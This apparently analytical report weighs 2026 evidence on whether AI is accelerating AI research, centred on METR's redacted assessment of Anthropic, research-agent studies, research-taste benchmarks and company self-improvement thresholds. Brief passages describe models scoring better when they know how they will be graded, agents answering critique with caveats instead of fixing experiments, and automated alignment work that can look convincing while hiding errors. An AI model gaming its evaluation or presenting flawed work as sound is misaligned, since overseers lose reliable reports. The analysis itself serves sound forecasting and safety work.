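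If researchers spent 10% of their time on such optimisation and AI made it instant, Amdahl's law would limit their overall speedup to 11%. That calculation leaves out the fact that faster training code also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. If every experiment at Anthropic ran 52 times faster, the compute bottleneck would almost disappear. METR later found that the pace of research there had doubled, which suggests that very little of the rise in the score carried over to research as a whole.

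### Code written and software shipped

Companies' records show what happens to AI's output after the code is written. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025 of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

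Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Causes other than AI may explain some of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and controlled for anything that affected the whole company in a given month. Their preferred estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold, though they caution that developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. The developers do not seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

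Reviewers could not keep up, as the company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Review was the company's next bottleneck, and the company removed it partly by automating review too. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but this is a coarse check on quality.

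Pull requests are still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and matched each adopter of AI tools with a similarly active user from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work unattended.

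| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used them. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work at the next stage. With that elasticity, the equal-weights formula used earlier for labour and compute would cap the gain from unlimited AI output at 1.26-fold.

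The cap applies only while people do the next stage. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI took over much of the reviewing in less than a year, so an elasticity estimated from past data may not last. AI research also depends on experiments that software firms don't run. The table is good evidence that a forecaster cannot infer the speed of a whole process from the volume of code, but the ratio of 180% to 30% may not apply inside an AI company.

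### Research questions with and without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on whole research projects. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model usage and rented chips to write its own paper on each question. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers.

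The agents handled the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and people had to fix only one fault in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who gave a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the authors had first tried, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the experiments. They finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly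 all the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the human reviewers, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that AI had written the manuscripts. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human ones. If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can do good research, companies could use its judgements as a training signal, and the gap might close quickly. But both papers were poor, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

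Agents have done much better on research with a clear score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that designed extra training to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, including deception and flattery, all measurable with public benchmarks. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse. The comparison favours the agents because it sets their best methods against single attempts by humans. Still, starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results, so they may not have needed human direction on these problems.

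The two results are compatible if agents do well when they can measure success but poorly when they have to decide what counts as success. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies requires such decisions. If most of it is improving known scores, AI could speed it up greatly without being able to write a good paper. Without a score, progress may also be hard to recognise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on vague, hard-to-supervise tasks could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice.

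The failures in these projects also show a limit of the time horizon as a measure of the gate. The agents had enough time and kept working for days, but they failed at deciding what to try and when to start again. A task's length is a poor indicator of how much of that judgement it requires.

METR is also running out of tasks long enough for the newest models. Anthropic reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. At 2,000 working hours a year, Lifland's 130-year horizon for an Automated Coder is about 14 doublings beyond 16 hours, and METR cannot currently measure them.

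### Research taste as the rival gate

If agents can already do the engineering, research taste may be the remaining obstacle. As in the AI Futures Model, better taste also gets more out of the same chips, so it is the main alternative to coding as the gating capability.

Taste is hard to test because the benefits of good choices may take a long time to appear. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) defines taste as judgement whose advantage appears only in later work, and measures it by following two choices from the same starting point through to completion. This would be very expensive for a project that takes months, so tests use short projects.

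*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well a model designs experiments and interprets their results when given a problem. The model describes each experiment in words, and a separate model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back, so that differences in coding skill don't affect the score. The eight tasks are unpublished and include choosing training data for a language model. Each attempt can use one chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

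The main score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a result that the model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the rejected papers, scored 0.84. Since December 2025 the multiplier of leading models has doubled every 3.0 months, compared with every 14 months before then.

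Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the quality of each model's final result, regardless of how much of the 40 hours it had used. That score has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration. Both trends can be right. As easy improvements run out, extra chip time improves results less and less, so a somewhat better researcher may reach an old result in half the time and still finish only slightly ahead. Takeoff models use the compute multiplier because it acts like a larger stock of chips. A forecaster who looked only at final results would see no speed-up.

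Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found none with a component that did not already exist in the literature. They take this as a sign that progress so far has come from fairly shallow optimisation and could slow if further gains need new ideas. But none of the human submissions contained a new component either. The tasks may not reward invention within 40 hours of chip time, in which case they cannot show whether AI is worse than people at inventing.

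The models also benefited from knowing how they would be scored. In versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was just noise, whereas the strongest human experts measured the noise at the start.

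TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on, and AI looks weaker in tests closer to that skill. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. This test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would succeed.

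*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) compared models' rankings of proposed experiments with the results. Six models proposed and ranked 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers, and a separate system attempted all of them. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the ones AI auditors judged most valuable more often than random picks did. Kanke could not show that choosing by rank was better than taking the first experiment each model had written down.

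Anthropic reports a more favourable figure in posts collected by PulseAugur, saying that Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than a human researcher 64% of the time, up from 22% for a 2024 model. Anthropic tested this on sessions in which the researcher had taken a wrong turn, so the result does not show that the model would beat the researcher's ordinary decisions.

AI has therefore surpassed the experts on one part of research taste but still trails them on another. A forecaster who treats taste as the gating capability has to specify which part, and could reasonably conclude that AI passed the gate in 2026 or that it has not passed it yet.

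### From a score to a company's pace

Nearly all of these studies measure bounded work that someone can check, such as a two-hour coding task, a merged pull request or a 40-hour search for a better score. Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work, but grading it required the original authors' expertise, and the study could cover only two questions. To estimate a company's rate of progress from any of these results, a forecaster has to assume how much of the measured skill carries over to the rest of research.

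Jaffe and Sherburn explicitly assume that taste in real AI research, including the parts of it they did not measure, improves at the same rate as taste on their tasks. On those tasks, the compute multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The real rate could be faster or slower, since leading companies run far larger experiments, many at once, and may not yet be training their models specifically for taste.

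Jaffe and Sherburn then put their measured rate into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings, which had implied a doubling about every 8 points. The chance that improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed faster than the last rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations. The 95% interval for their measured rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes the rate the model was already using.

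Their second calculation adds research taste to the feedback-loop estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, who found the loop too weak to sustain itself but left taste for later work. A doubling every 4.6 index points means better taste adds about 15% per point to the effective supply of compute for experiments. If AI directed every experiment and companies spent nothing on human researchers, the loop would sustain itself over most of the range Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the returns to better researchers.

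If a third of research spending still went to people, it would do so only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The favourable result therefore assumes a company that has already automated its research, so forecasters cannot use it to predict when that will happen.

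## Observations inside AI companies in 2026

Jaffe and Sherburn had to assume that skill on their test tasks carries over to real AI research. Someone inside an AI company can avoid that assumption by measuring how fast the company's models improve. Anthropic let METR attempt this in 2026, and METR published its assessment on 5 November.

METR's staff worked on it for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code and pull requests, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

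A clear acceleration would have surprised METR. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growing compute, so speeding up the whole company would probably take a remarkable increase in an input other than compute.

### A doubling on well-specified tasks

The main measure was Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and put the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. METR compares the past year's progress on benchmarks to that of the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, in a passage quoted by NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

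The confidence interval covers only one way of analysing the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Some members of METR's team disagreed with each other about this.

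Unreleased models account for part of the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported a 1.7-fold acceleration, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that were still internal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the underlying rate, but the internal models rule this out.

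The internal models provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would. dprkay notes that two of the internal results share dates with public models and infers that they are versions of the same pretrained models. The scores in each pair differ by less than two points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data quite well. In that case, Anthropic still accelerated, but part of the 1.9 figure came from a jump that need not recur.

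Claude Mythos Preview looks like a bigger jump above Anthropic's own trend than above the industry's. *How good is Mythos?* puts it a month or two ahead of the trend across AI models on many high-quality benchmarks, and on trend or a few weeks ahead on tests of cyberattack skills.

METR also lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The AECI favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration since then. If the normal rate was 20 points a year instead of 15, growth of 29 points a year is only 1.45 times as fast. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, and because the AECI has sometimes understated how much a model's real-world impact grew.

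### How much of the increase came from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. With growth at 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI assistance alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is METR's implied progress multiplier for Anthropic. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the overall pace and for a lower AI share.

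| Overall pace relative to the old rate | Multiplier from AI if its share is 80% | Multiplier from AI if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.8 | 2.44 | 1.90 |

Uncertainty about the overall pace affects the multiplier more than uncertainty about AI's share does. At the low end, AI would have made almost no difference to the company's progress.

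Research must have sped up by more than the headline figure, because models also improve as companies train them with more compute, and METR is confident that growth in compute did not accelerate. The extra progress must therefore have come from other sources, mainly better software. In Kwa's eight-parameter model, compute supplies about 37% of the yearly growth in effective compute. If compute kept growing at its old pace while total progress ran 1.9 times as fast, software progress must have run about 2.4 times as fast. Attributing 80% of that increase to AI gives a multiplier of about 2.1 for software research.

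Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. This was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to the Indian Express. An older Anthropic system card, quoted in *wunan's shortform*, gave a median multiplier of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users, and readers already suspected those figures were inflated. Infobae reports that METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

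Even so, METR's estimate does not show that the staff are wrong. How much a 12-fold gain in research labour speeds up software progress depends on the exponent on labour. With no extra compute, the speed-up would be 3.9-fold at Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 and 1.7-fold at 0.21, the middle of Kwa's range. The multiplier of 2.1 lies between the two. If a shortage of compute limits the gains from extra labour quickly enough, staff could be doing 12 times as much work while the company's research goes only twice as fast.

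Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the productivity gain without relying on self-reports. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before 2025, applied several standard economic models, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The analysis is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

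A simple model shows how a code count could be used to estimate gains in research output. In this model, output depends on coding and other work, with 40% of the weight on coding and an elasticity of substitution of 1. Eight times as much code would raise output by a factor of 8^0.4, or about 2.3. If the two kinds of work are harder to substitute for each other, the implied gain is larger, because researchers would have no use for so much more code unless their other work had kept up.

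This result depends mostly on the assumption about quality. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same work, the real increase in code is fourfold and output rises only 1.7-fold. Demirer and colleagues found a gap between code written and software released, which suggests that lines written with AI are not equivalent to older ones. Kwa's result is compatible with METR's, but his conclusion that the gain exceeds twofold is less certain than it appears from his models.

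### Other explanations for the speed-up

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a simpler cause, which is that large-scale reinforcement learning may have reached Anthropic a year late. Growth in Epoch's index roughly doubled in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, and OpenAI's models produced almost all of that change. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their growth also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

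METR accepts part of this, since it thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025. But that makes its figure of 80% harder to explain. If growth has stayed at about 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew, which would be a coincidence. Growth may instead have kept rising within the year, which a single average would not show. The published scores are too few and too noisy to tell.

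A late switch to reinforcement learning should produce one break in the trend followed by steady growth, as nostalgebraist says it did at OpenAI. If AI assistance is the main cause, growth should instead keep accelerating as the assistance improves. METR says some growth rates have recently risen further, which favours the AI assistance explanation, but outsiders cannot see which rates it means.

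Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with the leaders. A company that starts behind can improve quickly by adopting what others already know, and the drop to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models fits this explanation. But catching up cannot explain why a company would keep up the faster pace after reaching the front. nostalgebraist thinks that Anthropic has now reached the front and is improving faster than OpenAI. If so, Anthropic's scores over the next year will test Naam's explanation better than the past year's scores did.

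Compute could also explain the speed-up. Mythos belongs to a family of larger models than Opus, so a bigger training run might have produced its jump in scores without faster research. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against compute explaining the whole acceleration. The first model of a new size could still have brought a one-off gain, because training compute can grow steadily over several years while model size increases in large steps.

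The other possibility is that Anthropic ran many more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion. He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

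The figures above reproduce the effect. If software progress runs 2.4 times as fast, and labour and compute have grown by the same factor relative to their old trends, each has grown by a factor of 2.4. Extra labour alone would have made progress 2.4^0.55, or 1.62, times as fast. That is an increase of 0.62, or about 44% of the total increase of 1.4.

But the answer depends on which input one adds first. Extra compute alone would have made progress 2.4^0.45, or 1.48, times as fast, and adding the labour afterwards brings it to 2.4, so in this order labour accounts for about two thirds of the increase. When inputs multiply each other, part of the gain comes from combining them, and no measurement can divide that part between them. Also, if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made compute more useful, one could reasonably credit AI with the gains from both inputs.

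Tadepalli also infers the growth in research compute from the company's incentives. He is right that METR's statement about training compute does not rule out his explanation. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano reach a similar conclusion from the outside. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not establish how much came from AI.

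The difference matters for forecasting because a company needs money and chips to expand its research compute severalfold, so that part of the acceleration will end sooner than a gain from better AI would. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its current view.

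### The redacted evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information before publication. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. They did, and METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Even the full evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

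The AECI analysis is thus the only part of the case that outsiders can examine. Critics who redraw its chart or propose another cause for the break in it may be answering an argument that METR did not mainly rely on. The hidden evidence does not count as a rebuttal, since nobody outside can check it, but it is some reason not to treat the published chart as the whole case. METR does not accept payment for its assessments, although KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

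Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

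His second reason is a fair one for hiding methods but a weaker one for hiding results, such as how fast efficiency has grown or how close the company is to a particular bottleneck. Still, a competitor might learn where to look even from these results. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and points to OpenAI, which has published monthly figures on how well its AI performs real research tasks.

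### Assistance before automation

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions matter less so far. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. McCandlish understood METR to have concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research AI leads. According to its post on measuring the pace of AI development, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the August figure in September. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had led.

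AI-led work is too small a share of the total to explain the doubling. If Claude's 26% took no human time, people could concentrate on the other 74%, and the company would work about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). That is well below the multiplier of 1.7 that METR's figures imply. Most of the gain would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead, which is consistent with what the staff said. This is only a rough check, because it assumes the index is accurate and counts all research work equally.

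In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolates from the index that Claude will lead internal research by mid-2027, and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. But two data points don't determine the shape of the curve. If the share rises by the same number of percentage points each month, from 1% in February to 26% in August, it reaches 99% in early 2028. If the ratio of AI-led to human-led work instead keeps growing by the same percentage each month, the share reaches 99% around June 2027. Both dates would be too early if progress slowed on the last and hardest tasks.

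OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), saying that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The intern is therefore another case of assistance, and how impressive it is depends on how much human help it is allowed. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

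Naam uses the companies' own task records to argue against time-horizon extrapolations. He finds that AI completes research tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google with an 80% success rate. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faults in the tools. Extrapolations that convert scores on Epoch's index into METR's time horizon give task lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

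Part of that gap arises because METR times tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer would take, while a specialist in the same field may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for this in full would leave a gap of only three- or fourfold. But Naam also argues that the rate of improvement has not kept rising, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Researchers may have given the models harder tasks as the models improved, which would hold the measured horizon down. That is hard to rule out when staff choose which tasks to give to AI.

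Naam's figures come from OpenAI and Google, while METR studied Anthropic, which has not published comparable data. He and METR could both be right even if Anthropic's tasks are similar. A researcher who delegates dozens of 16-minute tasks a day can get much more done without the AI completing a long project alone. In that case, research can speed up without a time horizon of months or years, and a forecaster who waits for one will notice the acceleration late.

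In the simplest gate forecast, progress stays on its old trend until AI can do research without people, and then takes off. If METR is right, progress on checkable tasks at Anthropic had doubled while people still led about three quarters of the work. This is the strongest evidence so far against a gate that opens all at once. It would still count against the gate if late reinforcement learning or extra compute explained most of the doubling, because the extra progress would then have come from something other than the gating capability.

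Full automation may still matter a lot, because under Amdahl's law very large speed-ups depend on automating nearly all of the work. A forecaster who defines takeoff as progress at ten times the old rate could therefore still treat the last human tasks as the gate. But they would have to start from a trend that AI assistance has already made steeper, which tends to make the gate arrive earlier and leave less of the acceleration to follow it.

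### Thresholds that companies already use

AI companies have written gates of this kind into their safety policies. Crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger stronger precautions, so the companies need definitions that people can apply to a real model. Anthropic's definition is the doubled pace of progress described at the start.

After reading the assessment, Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that this "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just under two, and METR compared the recent rate with a 19-month average that may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline, which makes the threshold harder to reach. But the policy also counts an acceleration that the company expects, and it requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so the dispute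 over whether AI's share is 80% or 45% makes no difference. Cotra's reading is reasonable, though the published numbers do not establish it.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. METR also found that a staff survey was too small and too coarse to support Anthropic's conclusion, and that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, because other evidence from after the model's release showed that it could not do so.

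METR criticized the August report more strongly. After comparing the public and private versions with other internal data, it said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, including where the company stands relative to its policy.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses both capabilities and effects to define its risk levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its impact, compared with a 2024 baseline, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this from either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took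 in 2024, sustained for several months.

The High level describes assistance, so a model could reach it long before anyone fully automates research. The Critical level is closer to the gating capability in most takeoff forecasts, and the fivefold pace in its definition is well above the threefold acceleration that METR would not have been surprised to find at Anthropic. A company could therefore cross the High threshold while still far from the Critical one, and the definitions give no estimate of the time between them.

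A threshold based on pace also takes time to assess. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic's models of 15 July, almost four months earlier, had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. At twice its old pace, the company would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months.

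## Other routes to faster progress that run in parallel

Anthropic's speed-up comes from one company, where AI mostly helped people with their research. The date of a takeoff could also depend on other companies' work, better chips, or the money that AI brings in. "Parallel development" can mean three things. First, several companies may be approaching the same gate, so that AI passes it when the first of them succeeds. Second, other sources of progress may start a takeoff before AI passes the gate. A forecaster who ignores either possibility will predict takeoff too late. Third, a takeoff may need several separate developments and be unable to start until the last one arrives, so a forecaster who ignores some of them will predict it too early.

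### Several companies, one gate

Suppose a forecaster expects each of four companies to pass the gate in mid-2029, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. If the four dates are independent and normally distributed, the first company is expected to pass at the end of 2027, about a year and a half earlier, with a standard deviation of about one year. If one of the four companies gave up, the expected date of the first arrival would be about three months later. The first arrival is therefore easier to predict than any one company's, and it depends much less on what happens to that company.

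The history of science offers some support for this. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that independent duplication is the normal pattern, and that many discoveries have only one discoverer because the others stopped work when they saw that someone had beaten them. His explanation is plausible but hard to disprove, and a list of duplicated discoveries cannot show what share of all discoveries were duplicated.

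Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are a recent example. Epoch AI dates OpenAI's first ones to September 2024, DeepSeek's and Google's to January 2025, and Anthropic's to February 2025. After September the other three companies knew that the approach worked, so the four discoveries were not independent. But without OpenAI, another company would soon have developed reasoning models.

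The lead on Epoch's capabilities index also changes often, but in many cases it passes between models from the same company. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took first place between February 2024 and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, whereas GPT-4 had held it for 352 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead "changed hands 17 times", which makes the race sound closer than it was. By the scores Epoch published in September 2026, only nine of those changes moved the lead to a different company. OpenAI held first place for 94% of the time between September 2024 and June 2026.

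The time a rival needs to match the leader is more useful for a forecast based on a gating capability. The table shows this time, calculated from the same scores.

| OpenAI model | Release | First model from another company to score higher | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 11.6 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.1 months |
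| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.1 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 months |

The delay for o3 is a little misleading, because xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after three months. Many of the other differences are also within the margin of error. A bigger problem is that rivals could see what OpenAI had released and might have taken longer without it, so the table probably understates how much OpenAI's absence would have delayed the frontier. Even so, a delay of several months is small compared with the years of uncertainty in most gate forecasts.

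Companies that publish their models for anyone to download are also close behind. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from three months in an earlier analysis. The average gap was 8 points on the index. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is nearly seven months of progress, so the lag may be longer than four months. Epoch AI also warns that the index overrates some models because developers can optimise them for benchmarks. If developers of open models do this more than others, the true lag is longer still.

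The weakest assumption in the four-company calculation is that the companies' dates are independent. The companies read the same papers, hire from one another and buy the same kinds of chip. If three quarters of the variance in each company's date comes from shared causes, the earliest arrival is only about nine months before mid-2029, and its standard deviation is 1.4 years instead of one. In that case, having several competitors makes the forecast less sensitive to trouble at any one company but removes little of the overall uncertainty. Cases of simultaneous discovery suggest that shared causes are strong. Ogburn and Thomas thought that people working separately reach the same invention because the elements it needs have become available to them all.

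### Routes that do not need the gate

Now suppose that takeoff can start in more than one way. Let the gate route have a constant rate of 0.15 a year, meaning that in any short period it has a chance of 0.15 times the length of that period in years, provided takeoff has not already begun. The expected wait is 1/0.15, or 6.7 years. Two other routes have rates of 0.10 and 0.05. If the routes are independent, their rates add:

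expected wait = 1 / (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 3.3 years

Each of the other routes is less likely to succeed in a given year than the gate route, but together they halve the expected wait and raise the chance of takeoff within three years from 36% to 59%. The rates are invented, but whatever their values, an extra route shortens the expected wait unless it slows the others.

Even knowing when AI will pass the gate would leave the timing of takeoff uncertain. Suppose a forecaster knew that AI would pass it in exactly five years and that takeoff would follow at once. There would still be a 53% chance that one of the other routes would start a takeoff sooner, and the expected wait for takeoff would be 3.5 years.

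### The acceleration of 2024

The clearest evidence that AI progress can speed up without a gating capability comes from 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two joined straight lines to the best score on the capabilities index over time. In the best fit, the lines meet on 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, which Epoch calls a 90% acceleration. AI was doing very little AI research at the time, and a year later METR's first trial still found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down.

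The fit uses only 17 record-setting models, so both the date and the size of the change are uncertain. The 90% intervals run from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up. Epoch did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, which might fit about as well. METR's time horizon also accelerated, by 40%, and the best estimate of the date is October 2024.

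The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve by how well each predicts later results from earlier ones. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. But companies also used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power when answering, and had them write out their reasoning. These three changes came within a few months of each other, so the data cannot separate their effects.

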